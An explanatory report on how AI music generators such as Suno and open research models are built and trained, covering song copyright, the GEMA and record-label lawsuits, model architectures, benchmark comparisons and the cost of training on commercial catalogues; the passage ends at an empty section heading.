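# AI-generated songs: how models trained on commercial music make them, and how copyright holders and the music industry have responded

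## What the question asks, and who owns a song

An AI music generator turns a short written description into a finished recording, with instruments, a tune, lyrics and a singing voice. Suno, an American service, is the best known. Users describe a mood, style or genre and get a structured track in under a minute, according to the German broadcaster DW. Suno built the system from existing recordings. GEMA is a collecting society, which licenses songs and collects fees for their writers and publishers. According to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, Suno admitted, before GEMA sued, that it had trained on songs in GEMA's repertoire without paying for a licence.

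Arguments about such systems often mix up three questions. Can a model trained on commercial music make songs that people would choose to use? Does it need that music to do so? What can the owners of the music do about it? Answering one question doesn't settle the others. Listeners might love the songs while a model trained on donated recordings did almost as well, in which case the commercial catalogue (everything that a given label or publisher controls) was only a shortcut. Even if the catalogue proved indispensable, a judge would still have to decide whether copying it required a licence. An AI company could give that need as its reason for copying, and a record label could cite it as proof of what the music was worth.

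### Two copyrights in one track

Most recorded songs carry two copyrights, usually held by different owners. One covers the composition, which is the melody, harmony, rhythm and lyrics. The other covers the sound recording, which is a particular performance of that composition captured in a file or on a disc. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates the difference with "Rolling in the Deep". Adele and Paul Epworth wrote the composition. Adele and Aretha Franklin each recorded it, and each recording is a separate work.

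Copyright belongs first to a work's authors. For a composition, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, these are the composer and any lyricist; for a recording, they are the performers, the producer who shapes the final sound, or both. Authors seldom manage the rights themselves. A songwriter typically signs with a music publisher, which licenses the composition and collects the income. A performer typically signs with a record label, which pays for the recording and controls it afterwards. Collecting societies handle compositions. A radio station cannot negotiate with every songwriter it plays, so it buys one licence from a society, which divides the money. GEMA acts for about 95,000 composers, lyricists and publishers in Germany and more than two million rights holders worldwide, according to Music Business Worldwide's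 *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*. Full permission to use Franklin's track would have to come from her label for the recording, and from Adele's and Epworth's publishers, or a society acting for them, for the song.

Copyright gives the owner the exclusive right, with some exceptions, to copy a work, adapt it, and communicate it to the public, which includes putting it online for people to play. Under American law, the owner of a composition decides who makes its first recording. After that, anyone may record a version without consent if they pay under the compulsory licence described in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 50*. A wedding band that records "Rolling in the Deep" uses Adele and Epworth's composition but no existing sound recording, while a producer who copies two bars of Franklin's singing uses both the composition and her recording.

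Building and using a music generator can involve these rights at several points. To train on a track, a company needs a copy of the file, which contains both the composition and the recording. If the trained model retains a recognisable version of the song, a court may treat that as another copy. If the model's output (the audio it generates for a user) repeats the song's tune and words in a new voice, it brings the composition to the public again, but it may not involve Franklin's recording because the sounds are new.

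The lawsuits also divide between compositions and recordings. GEMA's claim against Suno covered the compositions of six songs but not their sound recordings, as Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* notes, while the American labels are suing over recordings. In July 2026 the Munich Regional Court largely sided with GEMA. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, the court found that storing the songs in the model infringed the right of reproduction, and that giving them to users in outputs infringed the right of making them available to the public. The judgment is not final.

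### What training is, and what a prompt does

A model is a program that computes an output from an input using a very large set of adjustable numbers, which are set by a process called training. In one common method, software first converts each piece of music into tokens, which are items from a fixed list of codes, each standing for a short slice of audio. The model predicts the next token in a sequence, and the software adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct token more likely. The software repeats this across the whole collection, and nobody programs in the rules of harmony. OpenAI's *MuseNet* (2019) describes an early model that learned patterns of harmony, rhythm and style only by predicting the next token in hundreds of thousands of MIDI files, which are digital scores that list notes and contain no sound.

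A diffusion model is instead trained to remove random noise that software has added to recordings. The trained model can then start from noise alone and remove it step by step until something like music remains.

With either method, the finished model works without the recordings and stores only the numbers. But in some cases those numbers are enough to regenerate a recognisable piece of a training song, which researchers call memorisation.

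A prompt is the instruction a user types, such as a request for a slow country ballad with a female singer and pedal steel. At each step of generation, the system favours sounds that went with similar descriptions in training. It does not search a library for a matching song. Users can also supply lyrics. DW reports that GEMA obtained its courtroom examples by prompting Suno with the original lyrics of songs including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool".

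### Before 2024

Computers have composed music since the 1950s, but for most of that time they produced only notes for something else to play, and notes can't capture the sound of a voice. In 2020 OpenAI released Jukebox, which generated audio directly, including singing. Its songs could last for minutes, compared with 20 or 30 seconds for earlier systems that generated audio.

Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020) scraped 1.2 million songs from the web to train *Jukebox* and paired them with lyrics from LyricWiki. The final version used only the songs in English, about 600,000. A user chose an artist, a genre and some lyrics, and the model sang the lyrics in roughly that style. The paper's examples of artists include Frank Sinatra, Céline Dion and the country singer Alan Jackson. OpenAI published the code and the trained model.

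Jukebox was not a practical substitute for recorded music. It needed about an hour to produce a rough version of one minute of music and about eight more to fill in the detail, so a three-minute song took more than a day. Dhariwal and colleagues heard noise and scratchiness in the results. They also heard no repeated choruses, because the part of the model responsible for large-scale structure could take in only about 24 seconds at a time. OpenAI's announcement, *Jukebox*, adds that ten musicians who tried the system did not find it immediately applicable to their work.

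Dhariwal and colleagues checked for copying by listening. They had the model sing lyrics from the training set in the style of the artist who had recorded them, and judged that no sample was noticeably similar to the original, though a drum part, a bass line or a few intervals of melody occasionally resembled it. Their observation is useful because they knew the system well, but they listened to selected samples and did not measure how often the model copied.

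The next system to attract musicians, Dance Diffusion, took the opposite approach to training data. Harmonai, a group backed by Stability AI (the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion), released it in 2022. It made clips of one and a half to three seconds, which a producer could use in a track as a drum hit or a texture. Stability AI said in a statement quoted by Music Ally (2022) that all the officially released models used public-domain recordings, Creative Commons recordings or music that artists had chosen to contribute. Jonathan Mann, who holds a record for writing a song every day, contributed nearly 5,000 of his songs. *Dance Diffusion*, an entry in an online catalogue of music generators, also lists xeno-canto, an archive of birdsong, and a dataset of piano performances as training data.

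Zach Evans, who created the model, gave his reasons in Weights & Biases' *Harmonai, Dance Diffusion and The Audio Generation Revolution*. Diffusion models can memorise the music they are trained on, and his team had no reliable way to show that a given model had not. A model that reproduced copyrighted music would be a legal risk and, in his view, "bad science", because a good model should not repeat its training data. He was thinking of Napster, the file-sharing service that record companies sued out of business.

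Evans was more cautious about releasing models than about training them. He said that he had been testing models internally on a lot of electronic music but had published none of them, and that he would eventually love to have one trained "on all known music". In the meantime, he expected enough willing artists to come forward to make good models. His colleague Scott Hawley was a little less optimistic. Hawley said the group already had terabytes of audio that it could legally use, but a model trained on it "doesn't know how to do Taylor Swift or Bruno Mars", because very little of it was commercial pop.

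Google researchers Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023) trained *MusicLM* on five million clips totalling 280,000 hours, compared with about 80,000 hours for Jukebox, if its 1.2 million songs averaged four minutes. They didn't say where the music came from. MusicLM turned a text description into music that stayed coherent for several minutes. In a listening test, raters heard two ten-second clips and chose the one that better fitted a caption. MusicLM won 312 of its 600 comparisons, more than two earlier systems, while real recordings won 472 of theirs. Agostinelli and colleagues left lyrics, better vocals and verse-and-chorus structure to future work, so MusicLM was still some way from making songs.

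They measured copying by picking training clips at random, giving the model a coded description of each clip and up to ten seconds of its opening, and comparing the model's five-second continuation with the real one. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, and 1% matched approximately, as defined by a distance between the two sets of tokens. Applied to five million clips, those rates would mean up to 10,000 exact matches and around 50,000 approximate ones.

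The figures may overstate how much the model copies in ordinary use. The test fed it the opening of a training clip, which encourages copying, and ordinary users typing a text prompt don't do this. Most of the closest approximate matches were also monotonous passages, which can easily match by coincidence. The test examined only the first stage of the system, whose tokens carry the rhythm and part of the melody. A later stage adds the actual sound, with some variation of its own, so a match at the first stage bears more on the copyright in the composition than on the copyright in the sound recording.

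Agostinelli and colleagues called for more work on these risks and wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point". Google had taken the same position a few months earlier on AudioLM, the system MusicLM is built on. Music Ally reported that AudioLM was for research purposes only.

Start-ups were also careful. Water & Music's *Why music AI companies are not flirting with copyright infringement* drew on interviews with several of them and found none that had chosen to release or license a model trained on large amounts of unlicensed music. The article treated Jukebox as the exception. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the start-ups held back out of principle or out of fear of the record industry, and Evans, for one, cited both.

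Suno and its rival Udio ended that period. By the spring of 2024 both were offering full songs with vocals to anyone with a web browser, and in June the record labels sued Suno. The labels have since brought a second case over more than 60,000 recordings. Suno has asked the court to pause that case until it rules in the first on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). In *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, Chen (2026) reported further suits in November from groups that own rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's tracks. As of December 2026, Suno has reached deals with part of the industry and is fighting the rest, including Universal and Sony, the two major labels still without a deal, as Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Universal Music und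 Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*.

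## How models turn text into a finished song

The architectures of Suno and Udio are only partly public. *LeVo 2* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the leading commercial tools has disclosed its method or training strategy. The best guide to how such a generator could work is a group of open research systems, mostly from Chinese companies and universities, whose developers publish their designs and often release the trained models. Some of these systems come close to Suno in side-by-side tests, which makes them plausible stand-ins, but Suno could work quite differently.

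The open systems share a pipeline. One network compresses recordings into a much smaller set of numbers, a second learns to generate new sets from a prompt, and a decoder turns the result back into sound. Developers disagree mostly about how the second network should work.

### Compressing the audio

Digital audio is a long list of numbers. A CD-quality track has 44,100 per second for each of two stereo channels, so three minutes come to 15,876,000 (180 × 44,100 × 2). A model that produced every one would use much of its computation on detail that listeners can't hear. Song models therefore work on a compressed version of the audio, made of numbers called latents. If the compressor outputs 25 frames a second with 64 numbers in each frame, three minutes take 288,000 numbers (180 × 25 × 64), about one fifty-fifth as many.

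LeVo 2, which Tencent researchers helped to build, uses these settings, and so does ACE-Step 1.5, an open model from the companies ACE Studio and StepFun. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's compression rate as 1,920×, but that figure counts only the drop in time steps, from 48,000 samples a second to 25 frames. Each frame holds 64 numbers and covers two channels, so the total count of numbers falls by a factor of 60.

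The usual compressor is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns a stretch of audio into latents, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the audio from them. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread instead of one exact value, and the decoder receives a value drawn at random from that range. Since every draw has to decode to something like the original, small errors in the latents have little effect on the sound. This helps when a generator produces the latents, because they are never exactly right.

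*WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical training loss for the autoencoder in Alibaba's song model. One term compares the frequency content of the original and rebuilt audio. Another comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two apart and so penalises artefacts that the frequency comparison misses. A further term, the KL divergence, keeps the encoder's ranges close to a standard bell curve. Gong and colleagues dropped the KL term for the last 100,000 training steps and gave the discriminator more weight, which they say sharpened the sound.

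Stronger compression makes a song generator faster but worsens its output. Chen and colleagues' encoder turns every 1,024 audio samples into one frame. When they doubled that to 2,048, the rebuilt music was less faithful to the original, with a signal-to-distortion score of 4.7 decibels instead of 7.2. They also trained an early version of the song generator at each setting. With the stronger compression, it got 19.2% of the lyrics' speech sounds wrong instead of 15.0%, and expert assessors rated its audio quality 2.1 out of 5 instead of 3.2. Chen and colleagues didn't use fewer than 1,024 samples per frame because the model would then have more frames to generate, making it slower and costlier.

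Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed the autoencoder in *DiffRhythm 2* to produce only five frames a second, in mono. This keeps sequences short enough for their training method, but they accept that it limits sound quality. They also noticed that real songs often came out of the autoencoder with garbled words or blurred backing, while songs generated by the model had these faults much less often. An autoencoder's score on real recordings is therefore an imperfect guide to how the finished system will sound.

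The latents of a variational autoencoder can take any value, but a language model needs items from a fixed list. Vector quantisation replaces each frame with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook, and keeps only that entry's number, which is the token. A single codebook gives a coarse result, so residual vector quantisation adds more codebooks, each encoding the error left by the previous ones. For example, with a single value such as 7.23, a first codebook with the entries 0, 5 and 10 gives 5 and leaves 2.23. A second, with whole numbers from −2 to 2, gives 2 and leaves 0.23. A third, with steps of 0.2, gives 0.2, for a total of 7.2.

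The compressor in HeartMuLa, an open song model, outputs 12.5 frames a second and describes each with eight tokens, according to *HeartMuLa* (2026), so three minutes of music becomes 18,000 tokens. Each token comes from a codebook of 8,192 entries, which gives a data rate of about 1.3 kilobits a second, roughly a thousandth of a CD's.

Quantisation loses information because two frames that sound slightly different can get the same token, and looking the token up again can't restore the difference. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Song Generation with Joint Discrete and Continuous Modeling*, tested how much survives by training simple classifiers on different versions of the same features. Accuracy at identifying genre was 70% with the original features, which have 1,024 numbers per frame. It fell to 46% with the tokens and 47% with a continuous version that has 48 numbers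 per frame. For genre, at least, most of the loss seems to come from compressing the features so heavily, whether into tokens or into fewer continuous numbers.

### Predicting tokens one at a time

An autoregressive model handles a song much as a chatbot handles a sentence. The probability of a whole token sequence, given conditions c such as lyrics and a style description, is a product of single predictions:

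p(x₁ … x_T | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁, c)

During training, the model assigns a probability to every token in the codebook, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and one of 0.9 gives 0.11. To generate a song, the software draws a token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats, so the same prompt gives a different song each time. Developers usually restrict the draw to the most likely tokens, such as the top 50 in HeartMuLa and the top 5,000 in LeVo 2.

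HeartMuLa splits the work between two networks because eight tokens per frame would make a very long sequence for one network to predict. The larger network, with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), predicts only the first token of each frame, which carries the coarse musical content, from all the frames before it. A network a tenth of that size fills in the other seven. For a three-minute song, the large network runs 2,250 times instead of 18,000. Even so, a test generation took 398 seconds before the developers optimised the software and 73 seconds afterwards. A separate flow-matching decoder turns the tokens into sound.

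Generating a song in order helps with singing because the model always has access to the words it has already sung, and it can end the song by outputting a stop token. But the process is slow because each step has to wait for the one before. Dai and colleagues also point out that the model continues real music in training but its own output in use, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it.

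### Starting from noise

Flow matching, the form of diffusion that most recent song models use, works on many frames of latents at once. Each training step takes the latents of a real song, s, and an equally large block of random noise, n. The software picks a random time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t) · n + t · s

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the song. The straight path between them has a constant velocity, s − n. The network gets the mixture, the time and the conditions, and has to predict that velocity. Its loss is the squared error between the predicted and the true velocity, averaged over songs, noise and times:

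loss = average of ‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (s − n)‖²

For example, a single latent might have a noise value of −0.4 and a song value of 0.8. The true velocity is the song value minus the noise value, or 1.2, and the mixture at t = 0.25 is −0.1. If the network predicts a velocity of 1.0, the squared error is 0.04.

To generate a song, the software starts from fresh noise with no known endpoint. It computes the velocity, moves the latents a small distance in that direction, and repeats until t reaches 1. With N equal steps, each one adds v/N. A single large step would not work, because many different songs could have produced the same noisy mixture, and the model, trained to minimize squared error, predicts the average of their velocities. Early on, that average leads towards a blurred mix of songs. As the noise clears, fewer songs fit the mixture and the prediction becomes more precise.

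Models commonly take between 30 and 50 steps. Distillation reduces the number by training a copy of the model to reach similar results in fewer, larger steps. It cut HeartMuLa's decoder from 50 steps to 10. Gong and colleagues used it to cut ACE-Step 1.5 from 50 steps to 8, and the model then generated 240 seconds of music in about one second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip.

A plain flow-matching model tends to follow its prompt loosely, and classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt. During training the software blanks out the prompt for some of the examples, so one network learns to generate both with and without it. At each step of generation the software computes both velocities and exaggerates the difference by a weight w:

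v = v(without) + w · (v(with) − v(without))

If the velocity is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, a guidance weight of 1.5 gives 0.8. Autoregressive models can apply guidance to their scores for the next token. Guidance doubles the number of network runs, which is partly why the distilled ACE-Step 1.5 doesn't use it.

Chen and colleagues found that no single guidance weight was good for both the vocals and the backing of a song. A higher weight made the words more accurate but weakened the backing, while a lower weight spoiled the vocals.

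The older and larger problem with diffusion is fitting words to music. The model generates all the frames in parallel, so nothing forces the generated voice to finish one line before starting the next. Jiang and colleagues' predecessor model, DiffRhythm, needed a start time for every sentence of the lyrics. The first ACE-Step avoided the need for start times by using an extra training constraint taken from a speech model, but this made the music somewhat worse, according to Jiang and colleagues.

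DiffRhythm 2 falls between the two methods. It cuts the song into two-second blocks and generates each one with flow matching, conditioned on all the finished blocks. The developers also tried other block lengths, which tested how much working in order helps. The model got 11% of the speech sounds wrong with one-second blocks, 13% with two-second blocks, 17% with four-second blocks and 23% with twenty-second blocks. They chose two-second blocks because the one-second version took more than twice as long to run.

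That result doesn't rule out generating everything at once, as WanSong does with nearly 25 billion parameters. Its developers report an error rate of 7.4%. Such a model may not need to be that large. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) cites Jam, a small flow-matching model that handles full songs with word-by-word control of the lyrics.

### Sketching first, then filling in the sound

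Most of the recent systems combine the two methods, using a language model to plan the song in tokens and a diffusion model to generate the sound. SongBloom, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), alternates between them every 0.64 seconds.

The user supplies lyrics with section labels and a ten-second clip of audio that sets the style. Software converts the words into phonemes, the separate sounds of speech. The planning tokens, or sketch, come from MuQ, a network that learned to represent music without human labels. There are 25 sketch tokens a second, each from a codebook of 16,384 entries, and the sound latents run at the same rate. A patch of 0.64 seconds is therefore 16 sketch tokens and 16 frames of latents. For each patch the system does the following:

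1. The language model predicts the 16 sketch tokens one after another, using the lyrics, the style clip, the earlier sketch and a summary of the sound so far. It also outputs a vector of numbers that carries extra information about the patch.
2. The diffusion model starts from noise and generates all 16 frames of latents together in 36 steps. It uses the sketch tokens, the extra vector and the latents of the previous patch.
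3. A small encoder condenses the new latents into one item and inserts it into the language model's sequence, so the next patch of sketch takes account of how this one sounded.

When the last patch is done, the decoder turns the latents into 48 kHz stereo. A 150-second song, the longest SongBloom can make, takes 235 very short patches of 36 diffusion steps each, or 8,460 steps in all. On average the system needs 1.65 seconds of computing for each second of audio, or about four minutes for that song. Yang and colleagues found that ten steps per patch worked nearly as well, so the system could run faster.

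Earlier hybrids wrote the whole sketch before making any sound. Yang and colleagues objected that the later part of a sketch contributes little to the sound of the current moment, and that a planner working alone can't respond to the audio. SongBloom also trains both networks together, on the token loss plus 0.1 times the flow-matching loss. The extra vector lets errors in the sound adjust the planner too.

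In ablation tests, which remove one part at a time, a small version of SongBloom had a phoneme error rate of 9.4% with everything in place and 110% without the sketch. The rate can exceed 100% because wrongly inserted sounds also count as errors. A sketch that contained only pitch barely helped (103%), and adding information about the harmony lowered the rate to 68%. The sketch therefore has to carry more than the tune for the words to come out right. The paper lists as a limitation that people can't read the tokens that work, so users can't edit the sketch.

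Other developers have tried to make the plan readable. The language model in ACE-Step 1.5 turns a vague request into a written specification with the tempo, key, length, structure and lyrics. It then adds coarse audio codes, five per second, and a diffusion model with about two billion parameters turns the specification and codes into audio. Qwen-Music writes the vocal melody as tokens before it generates the song, according to the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026). A melody plan can also be the starting point for a cover version. The report's own system pairs a language model with a flow-matching renderer.

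In all these designs, the renderer has to work from flawed plans. It trains on tokens from real recordings, but in use it gets tokens from a language model, which makes mistakes. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) addresses this by deliberately corrupting the tokens during training while keeping the clean recording as the target. It also gives the renderer the lyrics and style description directly, in case the plan has lost some of their detail.

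Dai and colleagues address two other weaknesses. Tokens lose information, and the renderer's errors usually aren't used to train the planner. Their language model still plans in tokens, but at each step it also outputs a continuous vector from its internal state. A flow-matching model uses both to generate a sequence of continuous musical features, and a diffusion model turns those into sound. Because the vector is continuous, the flow-matching loss can also train the language model, which it can't do through randomly sampled tokens.

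On 192 prompts, this joint model got 14.5% of phonemes wrong, compared with 20.3% for a version that used tokens alone. A small panel of five music experts heard ten groups of matched songs and rated the joint model higher for sound quality (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.1) and musicality (3.3, compared with 2.8). The two systems also had different renderers and targets, so, according to the paper, the gain can't be credited to any one change.

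### Words, parts, choruses and taste

To produce a finished song, a model has to get the words right, fit the vocals to the accompaniment, and develop the music over three or four minutes. The song also has to appeal to listeners, and developers now try to train models directly for this appeal.

The standard measure of how accurately a model sings its lyrics is the phoneme error rate. Software separates the vocal from the backing, a speech recogniser transcribes the vocal, and the developers count the phonemes that are wrong, missing or added compared with the lyrics. If a lyric has 200 phonemes and the transcript has 10 wrong, 6 missing and 4 added, the rate is 10%.

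Since the error count includes the recogniser's own mistakes, figures from different papers are hard to compare. Suno v5 scored 12.4% in Lei and colleagues' test and 22.8% in Chen and colleagues'. HeartMuLa scored 9% in English and 12% in Chinese when its developers used their own transcription software, but 19.9% in Lei and colleagues' test. The measure can also count musical choices as errors. Yang and colleagues observed that Suno tends to repeat the chorus at the end of a song, and every repeated line that was not in the lyrics counts as an error.

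A token that describes the whole mix loses detail in both the vocal and the instruments. Generating the vocal and the backing separately gives cleaner sound, but the two may not match. LeVo 2 combines the two approaches. A large language model predicts tokens for the full mix, which set the melody, rhythm and tempo, and a smaller one uses its internal states to predict vocal and backing tokens in parallel. The smaller model runs a few steps behind so that it can use the larger model's plan for what comes next. When Lei and colleagues removed this delay, the phoneme error rate rose from 8.6% to 47.1%.

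WanSong represents the vocal and the backing as different channels of the same frames, so its network processes them together but outputs them as two tracks. A producer can then change the volume of the voice or replace the whole backing. *SketchSong* (2026) divides a song further, into vocals, bass, drums and everything else.

Jukebox's memory was too short for it to repeat a chorus. Stronger compression largely solves this problem. HeartMuLa, for example, represents six minutes of audio in only 4,500 frames. Developers also label each section of the lyrics as a verse, a chorus or an intro, and typically train on short excerpts before moving to whole songs. WanSong's training started with 90 seconds of audio and later moved to 300.

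Yang and colleagues measured how much of each song departed from the requested structure. The share was 47% for the original DiffRhythm, a pure diffusion model. SongBloom's share was 18%, and it fell to 14.5% after extra training on songs with clearly alternating verses and choruses. Suno v4.5 did best, at 10%, despite its repeated choruses.

**Preferences.** A model that has learned to imitate a huge, uneven collection of music will produce uneven music. The usual cure is direct preference optimisation. For each prompt the developers generate several songs and pick a winner, w, and a loser, l. With p₀ as the probability from a frozen copy of the model, the loss is

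loss = −log σ( β · [ log p(w)/p₀(w) − log p(l)/p₀(l) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets the strength. The loss falls when the model makes the winner more likely, relative to the frozen copy, than the loser.

In preference tuning, software often picks the winner. HeartMuLa's developers chose winners by phoneme error, closeness to the style tags and automated quality scores. This tuning cut the phoneme error rate in English from 10.1% to 6.9% but barely changed the automated scores for musical quality. WanSong's developers collected human comparisons and used them to train models that score musicality, lyric accuracy and closeness to the prompt.

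Tuning a song model for one goal can make it worse at another. When Lei and colleagues tuned a version of LeVo 2 only for lyric accuracy, its phoneme error rate fell from 10.6% to 9.0%, but expert ratings of its overall musicality dropped from 5.02 to 4.77 out of 10. Tuning only for musicality improved musicality but made the lyrics less accurate. They got better results by training in stages, first on the top 0.5% of songs in each category, as ranked by a scoring model, then for lyrics and prompt-following, and then for musicality on newly generated songs.

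Those stages raised the musicality rating from 4.61 to 5.37, and the smaller model for separate tracks raised it to 5.48. By comparison, training on 200,000 hours of music instead of 500,000 lowered the rating by about 0.2. For each set of lyrics, the final tuning stage used the two songs with the widest gap in musicality score. The gap had to be more than 0.2, and the higher-scoring song had to be free of garbled or invented lyrics and closer to the prompt than the other. At a gap of 0.2, experts agreed with the scoring model only 73% of the time, so the song model may have learned some of the scoring model's quirks. When the researchers removed the scoring model's guidance from training, musicality fell sharply, but control over genre and instruments improved slightly.

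Fine-tuning may also reduce variety. The model card for ACE Studio and StepFun's *ACE-Step 1.5 XL*, a later and larger version, rates the base model's diversity as high and the fine-tuned versions' diversity as medium, although their quality is better.

### How the systems compare

The last two columns come from a single test that Lei and colleagues ran in May 2026. Twenty music professionals, none of whom had worked on LeVo 2, rated 200 songs from each system on a scale of 1 to 10. The test did not include WanSong or the joint model. The speeds are the developers' own figures, measured on different hardware. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

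| System | Design | Longest song | Speed | Overall musicality | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v5 | Undisclosed | — | — | 5.72 | 12.4% |
| LeVo 2 | Language models plan the mix and the parts, diffusion renders | Full songs | — | 5.48 | 8.6% |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | Language model writes a plan, diffusion renders | 10 minutes | 240 s of music in about 1 s (A100) | 4.76 | 19.4% |
| HeartMuLa | Token prediction, flow-matching decoder | 6 minutes | 73 s for a test generation | 4.07 | 19.9% |
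| DiffRhythm 2 | Flow matching in two-second blocks | 3.5 minutes | 120 s of music in 26 s (RTX 4090, a gaming card) | 2.95 | 11.9% |
| WanSong v1.0 | Flow matching on the whole song at once | 5 minutes | — | — | — |
| Joint model | Token plan, then continuous features, then sound | Full songs | 1.9 s per second of music | — | — |

This is the best like-for-like comparison of the open models, but LeVo 2's own developers ran it, and such tests tend to favor the developers' model. In Jiang and colleagues' test, ten listeners rated DiffRhythm 2 above the first LeVo, 3.77 to 3.56 out of 5. In Lei and colleagues' test, the first LeVo beat DiffRhythm 2 by 3.71 to 2.95 out of 10. The most believable results are those that go against the developers' interest. LeVo 2's own panel preferred Suno v5, and HeartMuLa's nine listeners gave HeartMuLa 70 out of 100 and Suno v4.5 76, although the HeartMuLa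 paper's abstract calls the system "Suno-level".

Automated scores deserve less trust. In the paper by Gong and colleagues, ACE-Step 1.5 scores slightly higher than Suno v5 for musicality (4.67 to 4.62) on SongEval, a model that rates songs. The human panel rated it almost a full point below Suno v5, and Gong and colleagues' own evaluators ranked it between Suno v4.5 and v5 in blind comparisons. The paper's automated scores also come from a version without preference tuning, so they can't show whether the tuning described in the abstract works.

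The claims about WanSong's quality are based entirely on automated scores. On public scorers, it roughly ties with Suno v5 and slightly beats Suno v5.5. Chen and colleagues argue that those scorers were trained on too few songs to distinguish between good systems, so they built their own from 80,000 human-rated songs. It gives WanSong 5.5 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for Suno v5.5 and 4.2 for v5. They may be right about the public scorers, but only their own scorer shows a large lead, and they had also tuned WanSong for musicality on ratings they collected. A blind listening test would be much more convincing.

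Each design also has a characteristic weakness:

- WanSong is by far the largest of these models, and its mild compression gives it more frames to process. The developers would have liked milder compression still but couldn't afford it.
- LeVo 2 follows the requested genre less well than ACE-Step 1.5 (6.2 against 7.2 out of 10, as rated by Google's Gemini). Its developers blame noisy machine-written descriptions of the training songs. Its token-by-token planning is also likely to be slow. The first LeVo took 147 seconds to make two minutes of music on the card where DiffRhythm 2 took 26.
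- ACE-Step 1.5 is the fastest and follows style prompts best among the open models in the test, but it gets the words wrong more than twice as often as LeVo 2, and the panel rated its vocals 5.6 out of 10 against 6.5.
- HeartMuLa often misses the requested genre (4.4 out of 10) and produces the requested instruments only 76% of the time.
- DiffRhythm 2 keeps to the lyrics fairly well, but the panel gave it the lowest marks for the sound of both the voice and the backing, which fits its developers' warning about five mono frames a second.
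- The joint model can't generate music as fast as it plays, because each of its three stages has to wait for the one before. Widening its continuous features from 48 numbers per frame to 128 kept more information about the music but made the songs worse: the phoneme error rate rose from 14.5% to 18.9%. Dai and colleagues suspect that richer features are harder to predict, but their experiments can't confirm it.

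## What it takes to train on commercial catalogues

Every system in the comparison above learned from a large collection of recordings that its developers had to gather and prepare. Training a song generator requires audio files, a description of each one, the lyrics of every track with singing, and enough computing power to process it all. The lawsuits are mostly about the audio, which is one of the easier things to get for a company willing to take it from the web.

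### Preparing the songs

A model learns to follow prompts by training on recordings paired with descriptions, but few such pairs exist. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* describes the usual workarounds. Some developers have a language model write the captions, some extract musical details from longer captions, and others rewrite expert album reviews. Machine-written captions cost little but contain mistakes, which LeVo 2's developers blame for their model's weak control over genre.

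Lyrics need more work because the text that comes with a recording often differs from what the singer sings. Yang and colleagues describe the lyrics they started with as relatively low quality, and they cleaned them with a chain of programs:

1. One program separated the vocal from the backing.
2. A speech recogniser transcribed the vocal. The developers deleted lines that didn't match the transcript and restored missing words.
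3. The transcript also gave a more exact start and end time for each line.
4. Another program marked the sections of the song, such as verses and choruses.

Without this cleaning, the model could train on a song whose lyric sheet leaves out the second chorus and learn to sing words that aren't in the lyrics it is given.

The recordings also vary in quality. Some developers filter them with software that predicts how much listeners would like the sound. Others keep the poor recordings but label each clip with its quality, so that they can steer the finished system toward high-quality sound.

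### Scale and cost

Ten million songs of 3.5 minutes each last about 583,000 hours in total. At 128 kilobits per second, a common rate for compressed music files, each song takes 3.36 megabytes and the whole collection about 34 terabytes. That fits on two large hard drives and would take about three days to transfer over a one-gigabit connection running at full speed. In uncompressed CD quality, the same songs would take about 370 terabytes. Encoded as latents at LeVo 2's settings (25 frames a second, 64 numbers a frame), they would take about 7 terabytes at two bytes per number.

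Most published training collections are smaller than this. The last column converts each total into 3.5-minute songs, except for Jukebox, whose developers gave the number of songs.

| System | Hours of audio | Equivalent in songs |
|---|---|---|
| MusicGen | 20,000 | 340,000 |
| Jukebox | about 80,000 | 1.2 million |
| SongBloom | 100,000 | 1.7 million |
| MusicLM | 280,000 | 4.8 million |
| LeVo 2 | 500,000 | 8.6 million |
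| Qwen-Music | more than 5 million | 86 million |

Additional hours seem to bring diminishing returns, since LeVo 2 lost little musicality when its developers trained it on 200,000 hours instead of 500,000.

Computing costs can be modest. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from published machine-learning papers, lists SongBloom's training run as 150,000 steps on 16 Nvidia A100 chips, which took about a week. That is 2,688 chip-hours (16 × 7 × 24), or about $5,400 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

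SongBloom has two billion parameters. If the computing needed grew in proportion to the audio, training a model of that size on ten million songs would take about 15,700 chip-hours, or $31,000. If it also grew in proportion to the parameters, a 25-billion-parameter model like WanSong would take about 196,000 chip-hours, or $390,000. These crude estimates leave out failed experiments, captioning, preference tuning and salaries, and a company training a flagship model would probably spend several times as much. But even ten times the larger figure is small compared with Suno's annual recurring revenue, which Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* puts at more than $300 million as of February 2026. Suno could afford the computing, but it did not have permission to use the recordings.

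### What Suno and Udio have told the courts

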